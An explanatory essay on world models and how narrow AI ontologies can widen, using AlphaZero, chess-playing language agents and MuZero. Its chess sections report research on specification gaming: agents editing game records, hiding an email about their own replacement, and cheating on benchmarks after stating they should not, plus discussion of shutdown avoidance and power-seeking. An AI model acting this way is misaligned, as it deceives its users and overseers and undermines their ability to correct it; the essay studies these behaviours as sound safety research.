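# Domain-restricted world models and when their ontologies widen

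## World models, their ontologies and what widening means

A world model is whatever an AI system uses to predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. The idea is older than AI. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry mental "working models" of the physical world and use them to try out actions before taking them. Some of today's world models are domain-restricted, meaning that they cover one bounded subject, such as the positions on a chessboard, the shapes of proteins or the traffic on a stretch of road. Others, especially those in large language models, also cover people, computers and money. A domain-restricted model may stay within its subject however good it gets, or it may widen to include things outside it, such as the people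 who run the system and the machine it runs on. The difference matters for AI safety because a system can plan to keep itself running or to gather resources only if its model can represent such things.

### The parts of a decision

The *state* of a robot vacuum cleaner is its situation at one moment, including where it is, which rooms are still dirty and how much charge the battery holds. An *action* is something it can do next, such as drive forward or return to the dock. A *reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens, such as one point for every square metre cleaned. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the best policy collects the most reward over the whole run. The world model predicts what an action will lead to, for example that driving forward from here ends at the sofa. *Planning* means using the model to predict several steps ahead for several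 courses of action, then taking the one with the highest predicted reward. A cleaner can also work without planning, because a policy such as turning at each obstacle needs no predictions.

The cleaner's sensors do not deliver its state. A bump sensor registers contact and leaves open which room the contact was in. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore gives every environment a state space (all the situations it can be in), a separate observation space and an action space. The textbook form of a world model, which *OpenWorldLib* (2026) sets out, has three parts:

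- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- p(oₜ | sₜ), the probability of each observation, given the state;
- p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each reward, given the state and the action.

In many modern systems, programmers write none of these by hand. A neural network learns a latent state, an internal summary of the situation that need not resemble any sensor reading, and learns to predict how that summary changes over time.

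### A disputed term

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a world model. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six different uses of the term, from the environment models of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to video predictors and generators of synthetic training data. They write that the term first meant a compact predictor that served a controller, and that its use then spread, partly because video was much easier to collect than records of actions and rewards. They distinguish a narrow definition, which requires a world model to predict what would happen if an agent took a given action, from a broad one, which includes any model that predicts or generates future states.

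World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, proposed a different division in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026): renderers produce images, simulators track how a world changes, and planners choose actions. Fortune (2026) quotes her complaint that a video model with physically impossible flames, a language model improvising a game and a physics engine "all go by the same name". The Shanghai group objects that her scheme classifies outputs, although a single internal model could support all three. The group defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing power. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), proposes splitting the label in two, keeping "predictive world models" for systems that forecast the results of actions and calling the rest "generative world simulators". In November 2026, *WorldFoundry* (2026) still described the lack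 of a shared definition as a fundamental obstacle.

Which systems count as world models depends on the definition. The rules inside a chess program are a world model under the narrow reading of Yu and colleagues, but not under a definition that mentions only the physical world. GraphCast, which forecasts weather by stepping hundreds of atmospheric variables forward in time, models a great deal of physics, but the Shanghai paper does not count it as an "agentic" world model because it selects no interventions. For questions about what a model includes, it seems best to count any system with a part that makes predictions, whatever that part's origin or format. Hand-written rules then count, and so does GraphCast, as a limiting case in which the only action is to wait.

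*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which have a separate component for the dynamics, from implicit ones, whose predictive regularities are spread through a large network. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer can read off the contents of an explicit model, at least when programmers chose its variables, while finding out what an implicit model includes takes research.

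### What a model can tell apart

The *ontology* of a world model is the set of things, properties and relations that it distinguishes. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, but its use in AI is more modest. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats "model" and "ontology" as near synonyms for what an agent predicts with. The cleaner's ontology might include walls, furniture, dirt and a dock, but not cats or electricity prices. Such omissions are not defects in themselves. As Zhu points out, a model needs only the properties that serve its purpose, and two models that differ in almost everything can be value-equivalent, meaning they give the same value predictions for a stated set of policies and value functions.

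People who call a system narrow may mean that it is limited in observation, representation or action. A limit on *observation* restricts what information reaches the system. For example, a robot cleaner with only a bump sensor receives no images of the room. A limit on *representation* restricts what the model can distinguish. If the cleaner has a camera but its model sorts everything into floor and obstacle, it receives images of its owner's face but puts the owner in the same class as a chair. A limit on *action* restricts what the system can change. A cleaner with only wheels and a brush, for instance, cannot open a window.

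These limits can differ, so a restriction on one is weak evidence about the others. Oh gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. A viewer infers a pool outside the picture, expects a splash and can say what would happen if there were no water. A trained model may likewise represent things its sensors never detect if its data contain enough regularities that point to them, so removing the camera does not prove that the model has no representation of people. The cleaner can also affect things that its model does not represent, as when its noise wakes a baby.

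Nor is inclusion all or nothing. Suppose the owner takes calls in the study and switches the cleaner off whenever it gets loud. Three grades of involvement are possible:

- *Exploiting.* The learned predictions record only that runs in the study tend to end early, and the cleaner's plans leave the study until last. Its behaviour depends on the owner, though no state in the model stands for the owner.
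- *Representing.* The model has a state for a person on a call, and predicts from it that noise will bring a press of the off switch.
- *Representing as its own.* The model also marks that switch as belonging to the machine whose wheels it steers, unlike the identical switch on a second cleaner in the hall. Modelling a piece of hardware and modelling it as one's own are separate achievements.

These grades are often easier to tell apart when conditions change, because in familiar conditions all three cleaners may leave the study until last. If the owner starts taking calls in the kitchen, a cleaner that represents the owner can change its plan as soon as it sees someone on the phone there, while one that only exploits the old pattern has to be interrupted there repeatedly before it adapts.

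### Kinds of widening

*Widening* is a change after which a system's ontology includes things outside its original domain, however small the addition. A molecular model would widen if it gained a single state representing the chemists who ordered the run. Gaining a million new molecules would only be growth within its domain.

Work on human belief helps to describe how an ontology can change. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone guessing what a cinema will show tonight, who considers French or German films and thrillers or comedies. Realising that the language may be hard or easy *refines* the possibilities by splitting each old one. Realising that the film may be a drama *expands* them by adding something the old list left out. Both changes stay within the subject of films. The filmgoer would go beyond that subject on realising that the manager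 picks the film after looking at who has bought tickets. That discovery also shows why new possibilities can change old estimates. Some economists and philosophers favour a rule that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed, so that if German was twice as likely as French, it should stay twice as likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not require this in general, since growing awareness can change how the old propositions bear on one another.

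*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether the laws they must respect are physical, digital, social or scientific, which gives a rough way to mark the border of a domain. A protein model that began to predict the behaviour of its operators (the people and organisations that train, run, pay for or can stop it) would have crossed from scientific into social laws. The paper also ranks models by capability. A predictor forecasts one step, a simulator strings steps together under different actions, and an "evolver" revises its own model when predictions fail. Widening without an engineer adding variables seems to require something like an evolver, or a training process that does the revising.

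Even then, the system has to encounter what it lacks. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) formally models a decision maker who starts out aware of only some states and some actions. New states are easy to discover, because a familiar action may lead to one, but new actions are harder. A decision maker who doesn't suspect that any are missing ignores them. One who does can play a special "explore" action, which finds a new action with a probability that depends on how many remain undiscovered and how often exploring has already failed. If that probability is too low, the decision maker never learns to play near-optimally. If it is somewhat higher, learning is possible but may take exponential time, and if it is high enough, polynomial time suffices. The model assumes that the decision maker can recognize a new state as new, which many real systems can't do. A program with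 a fixed list of states will treat a new state as one already on the list.

A changed ontology can also make a goal's meaning unclear. De Blanc describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and aims to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. His procedure searches for the translation between the two models that best preserves their predictions. It matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle position of the five about evenly between the two inner positions of the four, so the goal carried over to the new model. This case is easy because both models describe corridors and the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. If the new ontology has no counterpart for the things in the goal, the goal may have no definite meaning until a person or procedure supplies one.

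Which part of a system has widened also matters. A chess engine that a general assistant can call as a tool is as narrow as before, but the combined system has an ontology that includes both chess and the person asking about it. A system assembled entirely from narrow modules can also be wider than any of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith sketches an automated chief executive made of separate modules that predict earnings, generate plans, predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and divide the work. The system as a whole plans for the company, although no single module does. An audit that checks only whether each component is narrow can therefore miss what the components represent together.

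### Ontology and instrumental reasoning

Many writers on AI risk expect that capable systems with very different goals would find some of the same means useful, chiefly staying switched on and acquiring resources. Whether a planner can discover these means by reasoning depends on its ontology. A planner scores an action by adding up the values of the predicted next states, each weighted by its probability. If "running at noon" and "switched off at noon" are the same state in its model, they have the same value under every goal, so the planner can't aim for one over the other. Carlsmith includes this requirement in his account of dangerous systems, which must both plan and have "strategic awareness", meaning models good enough for answering questions such as what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program,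 plans but lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board.

The protection is real but incomplete. The cleaner that merely exploits its owner's habits still ends up avoiding the off switch, because it keeps out of the study, even though its model has no state for the owner or the switch. But it cannot work out that a quite different act, such as hiding from the owner under the bed, would work equally well.

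A system can represent something without having a reason to act on it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. It proves that, for a single decision, a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the reward. Its example is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. The posts the system shows can shift a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift them. If the designers instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, opinions no longer affect the reward. The system may still have every fact about the user's opinions, but it gains nothing by changing them. The criterion shows where an incentive can exist, not how strong it is.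 It also applies to the actual environment rather than the system's model of it, so training on actual clicks could favour opinion-shifting posts even in a system whose model has no state for opinions, which would be another case of exploiting.

Even a complete chain doesn't settle what an agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He notes that money would help him with most of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He adds that arguments for catastrophe need the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds the leading arguments for that claim unconvincing. His doubts concern what agents with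 wide models would choose, and a planner that models only the Go board never faces that choice.

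## Chess: an engine, and a language model given the same game

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, plans many moves ahead and plays chess at a superhuman level, but its world model contains nothing beyond the board. A language model can also play chess, but it already knows about computers, opponents and tournaments. Comparing the two systems on the same task helps separate what the task requires a system to represent from what the system represents anyway.

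### How AlphaZero plays

AlphaZero predicts using the rules of chess, which programmers wrote in. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program uses the rules to work out which position follows from a sequence of moves, when a game has ended and who won. Programmers also gave it a board-shaped input format, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much random variation it tries) and a cap on game length. DeepMind (2018) said its algorithms "know nothing about the game beyond the basic rules". MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own model instead of receiving the rules, and keeps only what affects reward.

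AlphaZero stores what it learns in a neural network with two outputs, written (p, v) = f(s). For a position s, p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. The input consists of 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them record where each kind of piece stands in the current position and stood in the seven before it. The others hold repetition counts, the colour to play, castling rights and two move counters. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.

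Before each move, AlphaZero searches by simulating play from the current position. At each step, it favours moves that it has tried little, that the network rates as likely and that led to good positions in earlier simulations. It computes every position from the rules of chess. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into its estimate for each move on the path. The moves that the search visits most often are usually better than those the network initially rated most likely.

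Self-play turns this into training. AlphaZero plays both sides, stores the search's move frequencies π at every turn, and applies the rules at the end to get the result z. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to copy. Training for chess took 44 million games and about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero later played 1,000 games against the champion engine Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined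 about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million.

### What the network learned about chess

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned concepts that human players use. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and calculated the value of each concept in each position, using formulas from Stockfish and 116 of their own. For each concept and each layer of the network, they trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula that predicts the concept from the network's internal activity. If a probe works on positions outside its training data, the layer holds the information in an easily readable form. As controls, they trained probes on the raw input and probes to predict random targets.

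Probes detected many concepts in the network. From 64,000 training steps on, a probe at the tenth layer or later could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead for the opponent before any search. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, were barely detectable.

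The team also used human concepts to predict the network's value estimate at successive stages of training. Material (the pieces each side has left) began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 steps. Mobility, king safety and threats followed at about 32,000, and by 128,000 the weights of the pieces had settled near the values in beginners' books.

AlphaZero's training result z depends only on who won, so the network came to value a rook because rooks help to win. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, call such aims "instrumental goals" and give capturing a well-placed piece and controlling more of the board as examples. Material is a resource and mobility is freedom to act later, so this is a small-scale version of the instrumental goal-seeking that concerns writers on AI risk. AlphaZero will also give up resources for a long-term advantage,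 as it did when it sacrificed pieces in several of the match games. Its input separates the pieces of the side to move from the other side's, so in a sense some pieces are its own. This ownership is tied to a colour, which the network switches every turn in self-play, and doesn't extend to the machine it runs on.

McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe shows only correlation, so a probe for king safety may be detecting something that merely accompanies it. Schut and colleagues came closer to showing cause and effect by intervening. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activity and found that pushing the activity along that direction helped the network solve more puzzles on the matching theme. The effect was largest for the directions that had done best on an earlier test.

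The researchers mainly wanted to find concepts that people do not yet have. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several that it rejected, then looked for the simplest direction that scored the chosen line above the others at every step. To check whether the network could learn anything from a candidate concept, they trained an earlier version of it on positions that exemplified the concept, and they dropped 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested the rest for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones, and dropped 27.1% of those.

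Four leading grandmasters tested the remaining concepts. Each first solved puzzles built around three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. With only 12 to 16 puzzles in each round, those gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions. The study is better evidence that AlphaZero has ideas worth explaining than that people can reliably learn them. In one of these ideas, White moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which makes it possible to give up the queen several moves later. This may go beyond human theory, but it is still about pieces and squares,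 so by the definitions used here the ontology has grown without widening.

### Why more search and more games stay on the board

AlphaZero's search tree contains only positions that the rules of chess can generate. A thousand times more computing power would add more chess positions to the tree. Events outside the game, such as an engineer closing the program, are not legal moves, so no branch contains them.

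Training has the same limit, because each example consists only of a position, the search's move frequencies and a result. McGrath and colleagues cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, which implies that no layer of a network can add information about the current situation that the network's input lacks. Layers can only make information easier to use. If two situations have the same 119 grids, AlphaZero gives them the same two outputs, even if someone is reaching for the power switch in one of them. A latent state representing that person would have no input to depend on, and it would not reduce the training error, since power switches do not affect who wins in the recorded games.

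Training can still leave traces of the designers in a network's parameters. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, self-play games could last at most 512 half-moves, and the original paper says that over-long games counted as draws. The network's input includes a count of moves played, so it could learn that a very high count makes a draw more likely, although this regularity comes from an engineering decision rather than the rules of chess. This would be *exploiting* in the sense introduced earlier, and it is probably the closest AlphaZero comes to representing its operators.

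### The clock, the memory and the opponent

Some features of tournament chess seem less securely confined to the board, most obviously time. The 1,000-game match allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero's network has counters for moves but no input for a clock, so code outside the network has to decide when to stop searching. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes a third output in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. This output comes a little closer to representing time because it predicts how many moves are left in the game, but it doesn't predict how long they will take.

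If engineers added the remaining seconds as an input and scored a player who ran out of time as the loser, the network would represent a clock. Whether this counts as widening depends on where one draws the domain's border, but it seems fair to call it growth within the domain, since clocks are part of the rules of tournament play. Getting the network to represent the computer it runs on would be harder. A search takes longer on slower chips, so a network trained on them might learn to prefer simple positions that need little calculation. Its play would then exploit the slowness of its hardware without representing it. To represent that slowness, the network would also need some indication of which machine it was running on, and training on machines of different speeds to make that information useful.

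Memory is more remote from the game. In the 2017 match, Stockfish had one gigabyte for a table of positions it had already assessed, so that it didn't have to repeat work when different move orders led to the same position. A larger table may well improve its moves, but the amount of memory doesn't change the position being searched, and no move on the board frees any memory. The engine's behaviour therefore depends on hardware that none of its predictions are about.

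A chess engine can model a human opponent without representing much about the person. AlphaZero's search chooses the other side's moves as it would choose its own. Other researchers have trained networks to imitate human players of a particular style or strength, and an engine with such a network could set a trap that a weak player would probably fall for. But the network represents the player only as a source of moves with adjustable strength. It has no state for a player who is tired or who resigns because they have to leave. Richer data might change that. If the records included how long each player thought and how late in the day it was, a state for something like fatigue could improve the predictions, and the model would have begun to represent people as more than sources of moves.

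### A language model at the same board

Benchmarks often give a language model an interface almost as narrow as AlphaZero's. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the model can only request the current board, request the legal moves, or make a move. More than 50 models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random, and the better ones then played against a chess engine. *Game Arena* (2026) gives the model a written description of the whole position and prompts it to try again after an illegal move.

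*Game Arena* explains that the model is told to play its strongest move because it might otherwise reasonably take the task to be a friendly or entertaining game. AlphaZero needs no such instruction, because its model doesn't distinguish a friendly game from a serious one. The language model can tell them apart before it makes a move, because it learned about hosts, guests, tournaments and cheating from text in pretraining. The chess interface therefore narrows what the language model observes and does, but not its ontology.

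Tool access removes much of the narrowing. An *agent* here is a language model that repeatedly issues commands to a computer and reads the output. If it can read files, it can observe the program that runs the game as well as the position, and if it can write files and run code, it can change things that no chess move can. Each new tool adds observations and actions. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, it can also add a path from the agent's decision to the reward that bypasses the game.

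The agent learns mostly particular facts along such a path. It already knew that programs keep settings and logs, and now it also represents this program's settings and this game's log. Whether that counts as widening depends on whether one looks at the model's parameters, which are unchanged, or at the running system, which now distinguishes things on its own machine that a chess-only system could not.

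### How often agents leave the game

Agents with this kind of access sometimes alter the setting of a game, or get help that the task rules out, instead of finding better moves. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it as an action that scores highly on the measure of success but that developers or users did not intend. They note that earlier demonstrations used a single toy setting, in chess or in noughts and crosses. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

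One of the eight settings bears on whether a model represents something *as its own*. The model sorts a user's emails, and one message suggests replacing an assistant. In half the runs this is the email assistant, which is the model itself, and in the other half it is an assistant for a different program. The researchers count only how much more often the model hides the message about itself than the one about the other assistant, because a model that could not tell which assistant it was would have no reason to treat the two messages differently.

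To find out what causes gaming, the team compared four pairs of openly available models before and after *reasoning training*, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for solving problems after writing out its reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% of its earlier level. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate written reasoning. Across the pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Letting an already trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at higher effort in at least one setting.

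Part of the rise in gaming after reasoning training may reflect greater ability, because some of the untrained models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. It is also unclear whether the training had rewarded similar tricks or teaches a style of reasoning that finds them. Trained models more often mentioned features of the setting that made gaming possible, such as being able to score well on a task without a real answer. They may detect these features more often, or they may only report more of what they detect.

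Newer models vary widely in how often they try to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten categories. In nine categories it counted the share of runs that included an attempt to cheat, and in the tenth it measured flattery of the user on a different scale. Overall rates ran from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In chess and Go, where each agent started from a favourable position and could hope to win honestly, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for Grok 4.7. A low rate in games is weak evidence about other work, since Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in 2% of the board games and in every run of the office tasks. According to the benchmark's designers, a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

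The rate of cheating also depended on the prompt's wording. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms of the day. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to show their chess ability with other players, cheating fell sharply. This suggests that some of the earlier behaviour came from agents that interpreted the task as allowing outside help, and that the rate in one chess test should not be treated as a model's general tendency to cheat.

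### Tools and prior knowledge

Access to computer files would have no effect on AlphaZero, because its input has no grid to represent a file and none of its 4,672 outputs writes one. Engineers would have to add both, then train the network on games in which files made a difference. A language model limited to three chess actions has learned what a file is but cannot access any. The specification gaming that researchers observe requires both knowledge of files and access to them. Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, and tools supply the access.

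In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin et al., 2026), language model agents play chess against Stockfish, which is limited to examining 20,000 positions per move. The models' parameters stay frozen, but between rounds each agent reviews its games and revises a store of notes, strategies and small programs for use in the next round. Nothing else carries over between games. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% to 73.3% of the available points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from almost nothing to 36.9%. All these scores come from games that the agents had not reviewed.

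The parameters never changed, so neither agent gained any pretrained knowledge of chess or computers. The gains came from what the agents wrote down and built, and from the computing effort this took. The experiment does not separate the effect of that effort from the effect of the lessons learned in the games. The agents' tools let them analyse positions and run their own code, but gave them no access to the opponent's program or to a network. Having tools is therefore not enough to take an agent outside the game, and what the tools can reach seems to matter more than how many there are.

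The store of notes also lets an agent with frozen parameters carry facts from one game to the next, including any it has come across about a particular opponent or machine. Testing the language model alone would not reveal these facts.

### An engine as a tool

An agent could put a chess engine in such a store. Suppose it writes one, or has permission to use Stockfish, and plays whatever move the engine recommends. The combined system now plays much better chess, but the engine is still as narrow as the one the general assistant called in the previous section.

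The engine determines which move is best, and the language model decides whether to consult the engine, whether to trust its answer and whether consulting it is allowed. Phan and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics, where consulting a published proof may be fine for an ordinary request but cheating in a job interview. In chess, the position and the recommended move may be identical whether or not using an engine is allowed. The only difference is what somebody expects of the player, which the engine can't represent, so checking the engine for safety would not show whether the system is using it honestly.

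A system that uses narrow components also takes on their faults. In the Go part of the experiment by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 improved considerably over the rounds, but its score dropped sharply after it made an error in building a tool.

### What "win the game" comes to mean

AlphaZero's model contains only one fact about who won, which is how the rules score the final position. An agent that can access files can distinguish at least three: the *board*, which in computer chess means the position that the players' legal moves lead to; the *stored record*, which is what a file contains; and the *announced result*, which is what the program reports at the end. In an ordinary game these agree, so nobody has to specify which one the goal refers to.

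This is an example of what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. The old ontology has three final states, win, draw and loss, with values 1, 0 and −1. In the new ontology, the board, the record and the announcement can each show a win, a draw or a loss, which gives 27 combinations. The old goal fixes the values of the three combinations in which all the results agree and leaves the other 24 undefined. An agent that lost on the board but got a win into the record and the announcement is in one of those 24. Three goals, each based on one of the results, would have been equivalent in every honest game, but they assign conflicting values to these 24 combinations.

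De Blanc's repair is a map φ from new states to old ones. If U is the old value function, the agent judges a new state x by U(φ(x)), where φ may assign x partly to one old state and partly to another. His procedure chooses φ together with a map in the reverse direction, so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the prediction back and compares the result with the new model's own prediction. It makes the sum of these errors, over all actions and in both directions, plus the errors in predicting observations, as small as it can.

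This gave a sensible answer in the corridor example from the previous section, but it is less clear that it would in chess. Suppose the agent sees the game only through the stored record, and the record of a lost game now shows a win. Matching the observations favours counting this state as a win. Matching the effects of actions may favour counting it as a loss, because if the old model treats editing a file as doing nothing, an edit should not turn a loss into a win. The two parts of the sum then conflict, and neither measures what the programmers wanted. The outcome may depend on incidental matters, such as how many actions the model has, and the procedure could even divide the state between winning and losing, as it divided the middle of the corridor.

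The assumption about editing a file already goes beyond de Blanc's method, which takes the agent's possible actions and observations as fixed. He leaves new sensors or motors to others, and newly gained file access falls into that category. He also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Even with nine corridor positions in total, his program found several different solutions, and he kept the best of ten runs. One alternative is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, which stays the same whatever the ontology. De Blanc rejects this because a signal only stands in for the outcome the designers care about, and an agent may manipulate it. In the chess example, this alternative would make the announced result the goal.

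A language model's case differs from de Blanc's because the model never had a goal defined over the board alone. It was given the English word "win", which allowed all three readings. Clearer wording can rule out some of them, and the changed sentence in the chess test may have worked this way. But agents also game tasks they seem to have understood. In a protein design task that Phan and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at it, then opened the colleague's file in the next step. It had apparently understood the intended meaning, so a better translation of its goal would not have helped.

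## MuZero: a model that keeps only what affects reward

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's model. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, learns its own from experience, so nobody chooses in advance what goes into it. It is trained only to predict reward, value and policy, so training pushes it to represent a feature of the world only if doing so improves those predictions. This makes it possible to work out when such a system would start to represent its operators.

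### Three functions and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a model made of three neural networks:

- The *representation* function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari video games, its input is the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
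- The *dynamics* function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction* function f has the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network, action probabilities and a value, which here estimates the reward still to come: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To choose a move, MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but through latent states instead of board positions. It uses h once to encode the current position, then g to compute each later step. The program checks whether moves are legal only at the current position, so deeper in the search it can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. This does little harm, because the network learns to give a low probability to actions that never occur in its training games. Training also treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the predicted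 result should stay the same however far the search continues.

For each training example, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes its first situation. It then feeds the recorded actions to g for K = 5 steps and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. The loss is

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

The three terms in the brackets penalise errors about the observed reward u, the value target z and the search's move frequencies π. The last term is the same as in AlphaZero's loss. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, which are much longer, it is the reward over the next n steps plus the search's estimate of what follows:

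zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ.

Here ν is the search's estimate, and γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

No term in the training loss compares a latent state with the board or the screen, so the model can drop whatever does not help with the three predictions. MuZero still slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, without being given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score.

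### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which scores a state by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here π is a policy, A is the action it picks in state s, S′ is the next state, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model supplies the rewards and the probabilities of the next states, so different models can give different results. Two models are value-equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

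T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T belongs to one model and T̃ to the other. If a learned model is value-equivalent to the real environment, planning with those policies and functions gives the same results in both, whatever else the model gets wrong.

Each pair of a policy and a function v gives equations that an acceptable model must satisfy. Adding pairs can therefore only rule models out, and with enough pairs only the true model remains. If the policy always plays some action a and v is zero everywhere, the equations determine the model's reward for a. If v is instead 1 in one state and 0 in all the others, the expected value of v(S′) is the probability of landing in that state, so the equations determine that probability too. Repeating this for every action and state determines the whole model.

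Grimm and colleagues also work out how fast the range of acceptable models narrows when the rewards are known. If there are |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions in which acceptable models can differ. With ten states, two actions and two policies, each further function lowers this bound by 20 unless it is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and ten independent functions bring it to zero.

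Even a very good model may not need to contain everything, operators included, because the functions in this argument are arbitrary. A function that is 1 when the operator is impatient and 0 otherwise would force the operator's mood into the model, but planning a game may never require such a function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires a model to match only true value functions, meaning the discounted reward that each policy would actually collect from each state. Several models can meet this requirement even when it covers every possible policy.

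The later paper shows that if no policy's value depends on some part of the state, a model can give that part any behaviour and still be acceptable. It also proves that if a model passes the test for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Adding policies to the test still shrinks the class of acceptable models, but even a test on all policies can accept models that are far from a complete description of the world. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error on this test, so reducing the loss pushes the model towards this class.

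### What trained models contain

A model trained towards value equivalence may not achieve it. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (knocking out bricks with a ball). They compared the rewards each model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards the real game gave. Over short horizons the predictions were almost exact. The errors grew as the sequences got longer, even for the agent's own way of playing, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents reached later.

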